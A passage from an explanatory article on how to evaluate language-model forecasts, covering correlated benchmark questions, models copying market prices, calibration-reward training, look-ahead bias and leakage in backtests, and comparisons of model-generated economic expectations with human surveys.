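independent ones. At the correlation of 0.1 in the earlier example, 100 questions are worth about 9. A thousand would be worth 9.9, and no number of them would be worth more than 10. To learn more, a researcher needs questions from other periods or from fields that have little to do with each other.

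ForecastBench can include forecasts of one economic series at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and a jump in the first week may determine all four outcomes. The 2024 comparison of models with people used 498 scored forecasts from only 200 questions.

Related questions also give an advantage to forecasters who gamble. Suppose every question in a set depends on the result of one toss-up election. A forecaster who says 50% throughout scores 0.25. Another, who treats one candidate's victory as 90% likely, scores 0.01 if that candidate wins and 0.81 otherwise. The gambler's expected score is 0.41, much worse than 0.25, but the gambler has an even chance of finishing ahead. If twenty models gamble and some back each candidate, one of them is sure to rank first. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. They quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who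 admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each was correct. By the winner's own account, the forecasts were not what they believed. Paleka and colleagues leave open whether current models behave in this way.

### Copying the crowd

If a system's forecasts have high resolution on unrelated questions over several periods, they must contain information about the events, but that information need not have passed through anything like a belief held by the model.

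The prompts for ForecastBench's main leaderboard include the market's estimate, typically from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a 0.994 correlation with these estimates. It gave the market's exact number on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its answers and the market's was half a percentage point. At the time, it was the top model on market questions, ahead of several newer models.

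*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a forecasting forum, estimated that a system that repeated the market price in its prompt would have had a Brier Index of about 70.9 on the market questions that had resolved by August 2026. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's best entry scored 76.6. ForecastBench's organisers also run some basic models on identical questions with and without the price. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 that a system would get by always answering 50%. Most of these models' apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged.

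Removing the market price from the prompt helps, but a model may still have seen the crowd's forecast in its training data or in search results. Paleka and colleagues point out that people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. They suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much each system improves on it. Few systems do well by this standard. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate. The comparison was demanding because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Cassi's entry and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the market in a test without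 that correction.

Dominus cautions that a forecast can resemble a market price without being copied from it. A forecaster who does copy a price may also believe it. One superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right, and someone with no better information may come to believe an event is 36% likely after reading that price. A model that had adopted the crowd's estimate as its own belief would get the same score as one that had only transcribed it.

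### Forecasts that belong to a system

Many of the best forecasts do not come from a single run of a model. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a similar system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster.

The system gives a language model a question and, if it is a market question, the market price. At each of up to ten steps, the model writes a "belief state", which consists of a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and a list of open questions. It then searches the web, reads a page, fetches data or submits a forecast. The software limits submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, so the model cannot express certainty in them. The system normally runs the whole process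 five times and combines the results. In Murphy's comparison with rival systems, a fitted formula then recalibrated the combined forecast, although this brought no clear gain with the main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recalibration can reduce the calibration error but cannot add resolution. If the final forecasts are well calibrated, that may be because of the formula rather than the model.

One question was whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five runs started at 50% and ended with an average of 57%. One of them dropped to 5% after its first search, rose to 65% when it found the executive order that renamed the gulf, and then submitted 28% because the site used fixed map images that might take years to update. The site did not make the change. Averaging is sensible because it makes a forecast less dependent on which pages one search happened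 to find, but it is hard to say whose belief the 57% represents, since the run that understood the problem best submitted 28%.

Murphy tested the system on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. Because the test took place after the events, it does not establish how well the system would do live, even though it used several filters to keep later information out. The system had a Brier Index of 73.3, compared with 70.8 for an earlier Cassi system and 69.9 for a baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies, with no language model. The lead over Cassi was statistically significant, but the significance test treated 791 outcomes from 355 distinct questions as independent, which may make the lead look more certain than it is.

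The written belief state raised the score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but not with GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why it helped. It may have made the runs more stable or improved the search queries. Either effect could raise the score even if the written beliefs didn't describe any state inside the model. The updating is also only loosely Bayesian. Murphy tried versions in which a model rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and software combined the ratings by Bayes' rule. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7, while the model's direct estimates scored 70.4.

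A researcher can still evaluate the system as a whole. To learn what the model believes, they would need to keep each run's original answer, before any averaging, capping or recalibration, and score those answers separately.

### Training on the score

Developers can also use a scoring rule as the goal of training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2026) call their method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. The model answers a question and states a confidence q that its answer is correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

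p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is correct. An ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one gives it no reason to state any particular confidence. Damani and colleagues found that their method improved calibration without reducing accuracy. They used factual questions and mathematics problems, but a developer could apply the same reward to forecasts once the outcomes are known.

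The p in this formula is how often such answers turn out to be correct, which may differ from what the model believes. Training could improve the model's beliefs, teach it to report beliefs it already had, or just teach it to say "55%" wherever it used to say "70%". All three could produce the same scores, so a researcher would need other evidence, such as bets or a probe's readings, to tell them apart.

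Paleka and colleagues describe a further difficulty with training on real events. A model that learns who won an election from one training question also learns something about who must have won the primaries. It may then do better on the next question because it knows more about that year, without having become a better forecaster.

### When accuracy is enough

Many users could reasonably reply that they don't care what a model believes, so long as its forecasts are good. According to the Hindustan Times, the company FutureSearch made 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with a prediction market. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user could expect. But nobody can make money this way by copying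 the market's price, and a trader who profits doesn't need to know whether the system believes anything.

A model whose accuracy comes from market prices may be of little use to a company that wants to forecast its own sales, for which no market exists. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Forecasts about AI have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI then solved one. One such miss would prove little, but Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

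Some of ForecastBench's questions will not resolve for ten years. Until then, a user can check whether a model's long-range forecasts are consistent with one another, but has to assume that its skill at forecasting weeks and months ahead extends to a decade.

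## Tests on past events and the model's memory of the outcome

A *backtest* avoids the long wait for outcomes. The researcher picks a past date, gives the model information from before that date, asks for a forecast and compares it with what happened. Researchers can therefore use decades of records at once. The data in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) include 91,357 news headlines about companies from 2012 to 2023. Collecting forecasts on these headlines as they appeared would have taken twelve years.

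Economists routinely backtest statistical models. They fit a model to data up to 2004, forecast 2005, add the new data and repeat. As Eliseev and Seleznev point out in *Fake Date Tests* (2026), developers don't usually retrain language models this way. They train a model once on text from the whole period, so its forecast for 2005 may draw on text from 2006. *Look-ahead bias* is apparent skill that comes from having seen the outcome or text written after it.

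Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define the bias by splitting an outcome into two parts:

outcome = μ + ε.

Here μ is the best forecast that anyone could have made from the information available at the time, and ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. Only a forecast with look-ahead bias is systematically correlated with ε. Because μ is unknown, a researcher who sees an accurate forecast can't tell whether the accuracy comes from skill or from training data that revealed the outcome. Each method of detecting the bias therefore needs an assumption about what an honest forecaster could have known.

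### How the outcome gets in

The most obvious way for a model to know a past outcome is to have read about it in its training text. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. A model that has read about both events may label the loan headline good news because it remembers the jump. The selection of text can also leak information. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of old financial news that includes only companies that still exist. Even if every article predates the forecast, a model trained on the collection would learn too favourable a view of small companies, because the ones that failed are missing.

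Forecasting systems that search the web may also find information about the outcome in the search results. Researchers usually restrict the search to pages dated before the forecast, but many pages have the wrong date, and the search engine relies on later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", restricting the results to pages from before 2020. The top result had an incorrect date and contained later information. The next was an article about how the Electoral College works, which has an obvious connection with that date only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Even if every page were really from before 2020, the choice of pages could reveal to a model that something political was going to happen that day.

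El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such leaks are. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each, telling Google to return only pages from before the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the opening date, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages and agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample of 134.

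Some of the leaks would be hard to filter out. A 2016 article about North Korea had nothing recent in its text, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which showed that there had been none by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which a page had revealed the answer. Its average Brier score was 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly and 0.242 with clean pages, which was about the same as without any search. Because these questions were chosen for their leaks, the gap shows how much a leak can distort the score but doesn't measure the distortion in a typical backtest.

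Training cutoffs are also only approximate. When Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023, it answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they stated in its instructions that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. A model's recall can also be worse for the months before its official cutoff. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that the errors in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures for most of the economic series they studied roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff, perhaps because people had not yet written much about those months.

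Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 could include this question because her death in 2022 settled it. But a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' 2024 set had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the date of the test.

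### Events that nobody could have predicted

Sarkar and Vafa looked for signs that a model's forecasts drew on knowledge of later events. They gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the opening remarks of 1,000 *earnings calls*, in which company executives discuss results with investors. The calls took place between September and November 2019. The researchers asked the model what risks each company faced in 2020 and told it to consider only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19" did not exist when the calls took place, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers.

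Subtler leaks are harder to prove. Sarkar and Vafa found "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" in 8.0% of the answers about 2020. When they repeated the exercise with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019, the rate was 2.2%. A sensible analyst might mention an outbreak in either year, so only the difference between the two rates suggests a leak.

Sarkar and Vafa also asked the model to pick the winners of elections to the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022, based on biographies of the top two candidates. The model was right 70–80% of the time even in races decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%, although political scientists often treat very close elections as practically random. Sarkar and Vafa downloaded the biographies from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia, after the elections. If some entries had been updated to reflect the results, part of the leak came through the prompt rather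 than the training data, but either way the test was not a fair measure of foresight.

These tests can detect a leak but can't rule one out. For example, a model might forecast unusually high 2020 sales for a videoconferencing company without ever mentioning COVID-19.

### Measuring what the model remembers

Gao and colleagues developed a test that doesn't need an unpredictable event. In the June 2026 version, they give Llama 3.3 a company's name, its stock market symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model and add the first two:

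LAP = P(up) + P(down).

Because the prompt contains no news, a high *lookahead propensity* (LAP) suggests that the model remembers the day, or at least answers as though it does. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, P(up) was about 0.9999. In the headline sample, LAP averaged about 0.88 in 2020. The model's training data ended in December 2023, and LAP never exceeded 0.0001 in 7,806 queries about 2024.

A model might remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test for this, Gao and colleagues had the model read each headline and classify it as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then estimated how well these ratings predicted the next day's return:

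return = φ × rating + η × LAP + δ × (rating × LAP) + other terms.

If memory improves the ratings, they should predict returns better when LAP is high, so δ should be positive. The estimates were 0.141 for φ and 0.162 for δ. A rating one step better went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when LAP was 1. A similar test on earnings calls and company investment gave a weaker result in the same direction.

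This is good evidence of a leak, but it has another possible explanation. The days the model remembers may be days of dramatic news, when share prices move further and a correct rating goes with a larger return. Gao and colleagues found that δ was no longer statistically significant in 2024, as they expected, but LAP was so close to zero on every date that the regression had almost no variation from which to estimate δ. That result is therefore less convincing than the collapse of LAP itself.

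The test can also miss a leak. Gao and colleagues model a contaminated forecast as μ + γLε, where μ is the forecast without a leak, ε is the outcome minus μ, L is how much the model remembers about the event, and γ is how much that memory affects its forecasts. If γ and L are both 1, the forecast equals the outcome, and regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of 1. Uncontaminated forecasts, which equal μ, also give a slope of 1. So δ would be zero if a model remembered some outcomes perfectly and the rest not at all, and used its memory in full. Gao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the slope rises with recall, and they suggest checking that assumption by estimating the slope separately at different levels of LAP.

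Crane and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory of economic statistics by asking it for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for economic growth. Government statisticians revise growth figures after first publishing them, and the model mixed the versions. When asked for the first published figure, it gave answers best described as a weighted average, with about two-thirds of the weight on that figure and one-third on the revised one, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

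They also tested whether the model's figure for one quarter was influenced by the next quarter's growth, although the prompt told it not to use later data. They measured the surprise in the next quarter as

surprise = actual growth − growth expected by professional forecasters.

With current and past growth held fixed, a one-percentage-point increase in the surprise was associated with an increase in the recalled figure of 0.27 points for 1960–1989 and 0.16 points for 1990–2024, excluding 2020. The effect did not appear in the full sample or without those controls, and Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The test also assumes a version of rational expectations, in which professional forecasters used the available information well.

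A valid backtest also requires the model to recall correctly when each figure was published. Claude often gave the right release date but was sometimes wrong by a few days. On a typical day, there was a good chance that it treated an unpublished figure for at least one of the main economic indicators as already available. When Crane and colleagues changed the prompt to reduce the number of late dates, Claude gave more early ones.

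### Changing the date

Eliseev and Seleznev wrote prompts that differed only in their dates. In one, they told the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the statistics supplied. They then gave today's date as 15 May 2005, listed the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), and asked for the interest rate a year later. In another, they gave the same figures but changed today's date to 15 February 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases, so its answers should have the same distribution over many runs.

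They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, collecting 100 answers to each version. All three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth. The largest differences were around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic. When the prompt gave the figures for November 2008 with the real date, the models' answers usually described the start of a recession, but when it gave the same figures with a date in 2030, the answers expressed more concern about inflation.

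Failing such a test doesn't prove that the model used the outcome. Kimi-K2's explanations for November 2008 mentioned interest rate cuts and financial stress, even though the prompt had forbidden anything after November 2005. These had already happened by November 2008, so a real forecaster at that time would have known about them. A model may also be responding only to the date. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, although large differences remained when Eliseev and Seleznev matched the months.

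In a second test, Eliseev and Seleznev allowed the models to use information up to the date of the forecast, and all three failed again. This time a model could fail because of what they call *context bias*. Its training data may cover the policies and debates of 2008 in detail but will contain much less about the background to a forecast made after its release. Backtests would then exaggerate its future accuracy even if it never used an outcome. Some answers did contain clear hindsight. Qwen3 cited a sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 when asked for a forecast as of 15 August 2008.

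### Telling the model the purpose

A model's memory can affect its summary of a text, even when researchers leave the forecasting to a conventional statistical method, as Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) show in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*. They had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls from large US companies and rate each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. In one version of the prompt they asked only for the rating, and in the other they also told the model that the rating would be used to predict monthly share returns.

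Cao and colleagues then calculated the return from buying the 20% of companies with the highest ratings and selling the 20% with the lowest. The data ran from January 2022 to December 2024, and the model's training cutoff was October 2023.

| Prompt | Average monthly return before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose not stated | 1.07% | 2.24% |
| Purpose stated | 1.55% | 2.27% |

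Stating the purpose raised the monthly return by almost half a percentage point before the cutoff, but made practically no difference afterwards. If the extra sentence had made the model read the transcripts more carefully, the benefit should have continued. More likely, it led the model to draw on what it had learned about later returns. The same pattern appeared in the ratings of each company's competition that Cao and colleagues used to predict earnings.

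Cao and colleagues found an effect about as large when, instead of stating the purpose directly, they put an exchange about whether sentiment predicts share returns before the neutral prompt. The transcript and the requested rating were the same, but the answer depended on what the model could infer about how the rating would be used. This is a problem for anyone who treats a model's rating as a report of its view of a company.

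### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore later events, which helps a little. In Sarkar and Vafa's test, this instruction reduced the share of answers about 2020 that mentioned COVID-19 from 12.2% to 6.8%. Cao and colleagues found that telling the model to avoid hindsight reduced the purpose effect but did not remove it. The instruction may also make leaks harder to notice, since a model can stop mentioning an event while its answers still depend on it.

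Researchers can also hide names and dates so that the model doesn't recognise the case. Sarkar and Vafa removed the company's name from 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified the company 70% of the time, or 61% when they removed its products as well. In another set of calls without dates, the model's guesses of the year correlated with the true year at 0.79. Removing more text would make identification harder, but would also take away information that an honest forecaster needs. Sarkar and Vafa note that "slow and steady" may mean something different for a manufacturer than for a technology firm.

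Using only events after the training cutoff is much safer, especially if the researcher waits until after the model's release, as Paleka and colleagues suggest. Bybee, for example, checked whether results held up after the cutoff. But the samples are small. Gao and colleagues had 7,568 headlines for 2024, less than a tenth of their earlier sample, and these covered only one year of the stock market. A year of economic growth data has only four quarterly figures.

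Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff does not reliably detect a leak, because some periods are easier to predict than others. In Gao and colleagues' data, a rating one step better went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher before the cutoff and 0.44 points higher after it. From these figures alone, a reader might conclude that memory had not helped. The returns in Cao and colleagues' study also rose after the cutoff, even though the advantage of knowing the purpose disappeared.

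For systems that search, a frozen archive prevents the leaks that come from live search engines. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, built one from 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. For each of 216 resolved questions from Polymarket, the software returned only material written before the forecast date. The archive can't remove what a model learned in training, so Ye and colleagues used nine models older than the events, which meant using fairly small ones, with at most 32 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts). *WorldReasoner* (2026) describes a similar archive, combined with a filter based on each model's training cutoff.

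Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best score fell from 0.214 without search to 0.179 with it. But Ye and colleagues had selected the questions with a program that was given the outcomes and looked for posts supporting them, keeping only questions with strong evidence. Search probably helps less on questions chosen without using the outcomes. It also made forecasts worse where the posts mostly expressed enthusiasm. On questions about whether a song would reach number one, models without search usually gave the correct answer, "no", while models that had read fans' posts often answered "yes".

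The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. Sarkar's *StoriesLM* is a family of such models trained on American newspapers from the first half of the twentieth century, each with one more year of text than the last. More recent models are larger. Gao and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Kelly, Malamud and colleagues with 4 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues cite *Talkie*, which has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930. Both are smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Gao and colleagues tested. Training a separate model for each year is expensive, and Eliseev and Seleznev note that the smaller size of these models affects their quality. If one of them forecasts poorly, a researcher can't tell whether a larger model with the same cutoff would have done better.

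A cheaper alternative is to use an existing model from the right period, as Anesti and colleagues did to study inflation in 2022. The model will be weaker than current ones, and suitable models exist only for recent years. Crane and colleagues point out that even if the main training text has an early cutoff, later training can still pass on the influence of people who know what happened next.

### Foresight and belief

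Look-ahead bias is a defect in a test of foresight, but the model may still believe the outcome it remembers. When Llama 3.3 gives a probability of 0.9999 that Kodak's shares rose on 29 July 2020, the number may be a good estimate of the model's confidence about that day, even though it is useless as evidence of forecasting skill.

Ye and colleagues describe the target of a backtest as the probability that the model would have given at the earlier date. A model that has read about the pandemic no longer holds the view of 2020 that it would have held in 2019. If it follows an instruction to ignore later events, its answer is closer to playing a persona than to reporting its own belief. A model trained only on text up to 2019 would have no later events to ignore, but it would be a different model, and its beliefs might not match those that the first model would have had.

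Even if no information about the outcome leaks into a backtest, the model may have copied a forecast that someone else made before the event. If the aim is to recover what people expected in 2019, a faithful imitation should fail to predict the pandemic, as most people did.

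## Comparing generated expectations with survey averages

When a model is meant to reproduce what people expected, researchers can compare its answers with surveys from the time. Some surveys of investors and forecasters go back decades, and the comparison is valid even if the respondents' forecasts were wrong. Bybee made such comparisons for expectations generated with GPT-3.5.

### From headlines to a monthly series

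Bybee drew 300 articles at random from each month of the *Wall Street Journal* between 1984 and 2021 and gave the model their headlines one at a time. For each headline, Bybee asked separately whether the news would increase or decrease each of 14 quantities, including US consumer prices and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The model had to answer "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain" and add a confidence level, a magnitude and a short explanation. One headline from 1989 reported a deal that opened Japan's mobile phone market to American firms. The model predicted that share prices would rise, because the firms could grow, and that unemployment and consumer prices would fall.

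To turn these answers into a series, Bybee used a *balance statistic*, which several opinion surveys also use:

balance = (increases − decreases) / (increases + decreases).

The balance runs from −1 to 1. Over the whole period, about 15% of the model's answers to the S&P 500 questions were "increase", 27% were "decrease" and 58% were "uncertain". In a month with exactly those shares, 300 headlines would give 45 increases, 81 decreases and 174 uncertain answers, and the balance would be (45 − 81) / (45 + 81), or −0.29.

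The balance excludes uncertain answers, so a month with one "increase" and 299 "uncertain" answers would have the same balance, 1, as a month with 300 increases. This makes some series noisy. For housing starts, the model was uncertain 92% of the time, which leaves about 25 headlines in a typical month. The random choice of articles alone would give that balance a standard error of nearly 0.2. The formula also ignores the confidence and magnitude that the model supplied.

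The level of the balance means little. The S&P 500 rose more than twentyfold over these years, although its typical balance of about −0.3 suggests a falling market. Bybee therefore relied mainly on correlations, which show whether the balance was higher than usual when survey respondents were more optimistic than usual.

### Agreement with surveys

For share returns, Bybee used a survey of individual investors about the next six months and a survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) about the next twelve. The model's answers, averaged over three months, had a correlation of 0.35 with the investors' monthly figures and 0.59 with the CFOs' quarterly ones, for a mean of 0.47. Greenwood and Shleifer had earlier found an average correlation of 0.43 among human surveys of expected returns, so the model's answers correlated with the surveys about as strongly as human surveys correlated with one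 another.

This is a sensible benchmark, since no series can closely match two surveys that disagree. But the 0.43 comes from a larger set of surveys, so the comparison is rough. The agreement is also fairly loose, because a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the investors' answers, and a correlation of 0.59 for 35%.

Bybee then compared the generated expectations with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' forecasts of inflation, unemployment, growth and other quantities every quarter. If their forecast of next year's inflation rises from 2% to 2.5%, the *level* is 2.5% and the *revision* is 0.5 percentage points. Across 13 quantities, the generated expectations had a correlation of 0.26 with revisions but only 0.07 with levels, which was not statistically different from zero. For consumer price inflation, the correlation was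 0.34 with revisions and −0.12 with levels.

Bybee expected revisions to fit better because the model was responding to recent news. The wording of the prompt probably contributed, since it asked what a piece of news would change and gave no figure for current inflation. In an earlier version of the study, *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, Bybee (2023) points out that the same fixed model read every article in isolation. It could have become more cautious after a market crash only if the headlines were already cautious. The series is therefore closer to a record of how news changes expectations than of the expectations themselves. A researcher who wanted the level would have to add up the changes, and any constant bias in the answers would accumulate.

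### Sharing people's mistakes

Agreement with a survey doesn't by itself show that a model imitates people. Suppose a human panel and a statistical program each produce the best possible forecast plus an independent error. If the best forecast has a variance of 3 and each error has a variance of 1, the two sets of forecasts have a correlation of 3/4. Any competent forecaster would agree with the panel to some extent. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of imitation, because there are many possible mistakes and two unrelated methods are unlikely to make the same one.

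Investors tend to be optimistic about share returns after prices have risen and when prices are high relative to dividends, although high prices have usually preceded low returns. Bybee compared the generated expectations with the two surveys on eight measures of this kind. The correlations had the same sign in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and the generated expectations, like the surveys, were negatively correlated with later returns. The sizes of the correlations matched less well. The correlation with one statistical forecast of returns was −0.23 for the investor survey and −0.60 for the generated expectations, which were therefore more wrong than the survey on this measure.

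In the talk published by Chicago Booth, Bybee uses the model's explanations to trace this mistake to its treatment of good news about profits as a reason for share prices to rise later, when prices should already reflect the news. That is a plausible human error, but the prompt may have produced it. The prompt gave no time horizon, and "increase" may correctly describe how prices respond on the day of the news. That answer becomes a mistake only when a researcher compares it with survey questions about the next six or twelve months. Asking about returns from the following day onwards would help separate the two explanations.

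For the professional forecasters, Bybee used a regression that Coibion and Gorodnichenko introduced in 2015:

outcome − forecast = α + β × revision + noise.

Suppose forecasters raise their inflation forecast from 2% to 2.5%, and inflation turns out to be 3%. The revision is 0.5 points and so is the remaining error. If this happens on average, β is 1 and the forecasters *underreact*, because they move in the right direction but not far enough. A negative β means they overreact. If they used all available information well, β would be zero, since they know their own revision and could have corrected for any error it predicted.

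The average forecast can underreact even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose that each quarter a share λ of forecasters keep their old forecast and the rest switch to the best available one. The average then moves only 1 − λ of the way to the best forecast, leaving λ of the distance, so β = λ/(1 − λ). If half of them update, β is 1. A model that makes a new forecast for every headline cannot underreact for this reason, so a survey and a model could have the same β for different reasons.

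Bybee could not calculate the model's own forecast errors because the balance statistic isn't in percentage points of inflation or growth. Bybee instead tested whether the generated expectations predicted the professionals' errors, and found a pooled correlation of 0.14. The professionals' own revisions had a similar correlation with their errors (0.12), but it was not statistically significant. Bybee interprets the result as the model matching human underreaction. However, it shows only that when headlines led the model to answer "increase", the professionals' forecasts more often turned out too low. The professionals underreacted to the news, but this doesn't show that the model did too.

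The human pattern may not be stable either. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), Stillwagon (2026) applied this regression to the US survey but let the relation change over time, and the usual conclusions reversed. A model that always reacts to news in the same way might therefore match the average of several human patterns without matching any of them.

Shared mistakes could also come from the newspaper. If headlines are gloomier than the facts warrant, forecasts based on them will be too pessimistic, even those made by simply counting cheerful and gloomy words. In a longer set of Bybee's generated series, a single common factor accounted for 85% of the variation, so answers to questions about quite different quantities mostly reflected one general mood. This is some evidence for the newspaper explanation, but it is not conclusive, because the real economy also has good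 and bad times that affect most quantities together. Running a simple word count through the same tests would show how much the language model adds.

### Whether leaks would weaken the result

GPT-3.5's training data ran until September 2021, so it could have covered almost everything in the sample. Bybee therefore repeated the comparison with articles from September 2021 to March 2023. This gave 79 weekly observations for the investor survey but only five quarterly observations for the professional forecasters. To allow for the small sample, Bybee drew 500 random samples of the same size from the earlier period. The correlations after the cutoff were similar to those in the earlier samples, and if anything towards the upper end of their range.

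This is good evidence that memory does not explain the whole result. But the 79 weeks are not independent tests, because investors' mood changes slowly and one episode, the rise in inflation and interest rates, dominated the period.

Bybee also argues that a leak would make the findings less likely. A model that had memorized what happened would forecast better, so its expectations would look more rational and less like people's. This argument is convincing for share returns, because the generated expectations were negatively correlated with later returns, and memorizing those returns should have made the correlation positive.

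The argument fails for the Coibion–Gorodnichenko result. Suppose the professionals forecast 2% inflation and the outcome is 4%. A model that has memorized the 4% figure may answer "increase" to headlines from that period, and its answers will then appear to predict the professionals' error. Such a leak would produce the same correlation that Bybee interprets as human underreaction.

The argument also assumes that the model would remember outcomes rather than opinions. Many writers have described investors' optimism during the dot-com boom. A model that recognised the period from a headline could reproduce that optimism from memory, which would bring its answers closer to the surveys. In a further test in the earlier version, Bybee found that the outcomes did not explain the model's answers better than the professionals' revisions did. This makes remembered outcomes a less likely explanation,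 but a model that remembered opinions would pass the same test.

### Starting points and reactions

A correlation with a survey does not show how the model arrived at its answers. Chaudhry suggests separating the model's *prior*, what it expects before reading any news, from its reaction to the news:

expectation = θ × signal + (1 − θ) × prior.

With a prior of 2% inflation, a signal of 4% and a θ of 0.25, the expectation is 2.5%. The right θ depends on how reliable the signal is. If 0.25 is right, a forecaster who uses 0.5 and arrives at 3% has overreacted.

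Chaudhry proposes finding the model's prior by giving it irrelevant headlines, such as celebrity gossip, and removing the "uncertain" option. If 60% of the model's answers are then that the S&P 500 will rise, that is its prior, which a researcher can compare with historical frequencies and with surveys of people. The forced answers might instead reflect the wording of the prompt. For example, "increase" comes before "decrease" in Bybee's prompt, and some models may choose the first option more often. Reversing the order would test for this. Reading the probability of each answer from the model would also be better than counting answers, because at temperature zero a model that gave "increase" a slightly higher probability would choose it every time.

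Chaudhry proposes altering headlines to test how the model's expectations react to news. Share prices have often risen when companies' cash flows were growing, so it is hard to tell whether optimistic investors are extrapolating from past returns or from past growth. A researcher can write some headlines that combine high returns with weak growth and others that combine low returns with strong growth, then see which make the model more optimistic. Another proposal is to leave out all articles on one topic, such as inflation, and see whether the generated series still predicts forecast errors. These experiments would reveal a good deal about the model, but researchers would also have to show people the altered headlines to find out whether they react in the same way.

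### Whose expectations they are

Bybee asks whose beliefs the model's answers represent, and suggests that a model trained on varied text may be something like a "representative agent". The evidence fits that description only loosely. The same method produces series that correlate with the expectations of individual investors, financial executives and professional forecasters, which suggests that it captures what these groups have in common. To attribute the generated expectations to one group, a researcher would need to look at periods when the groups disagreed and see whose survey answers they matched most closely.

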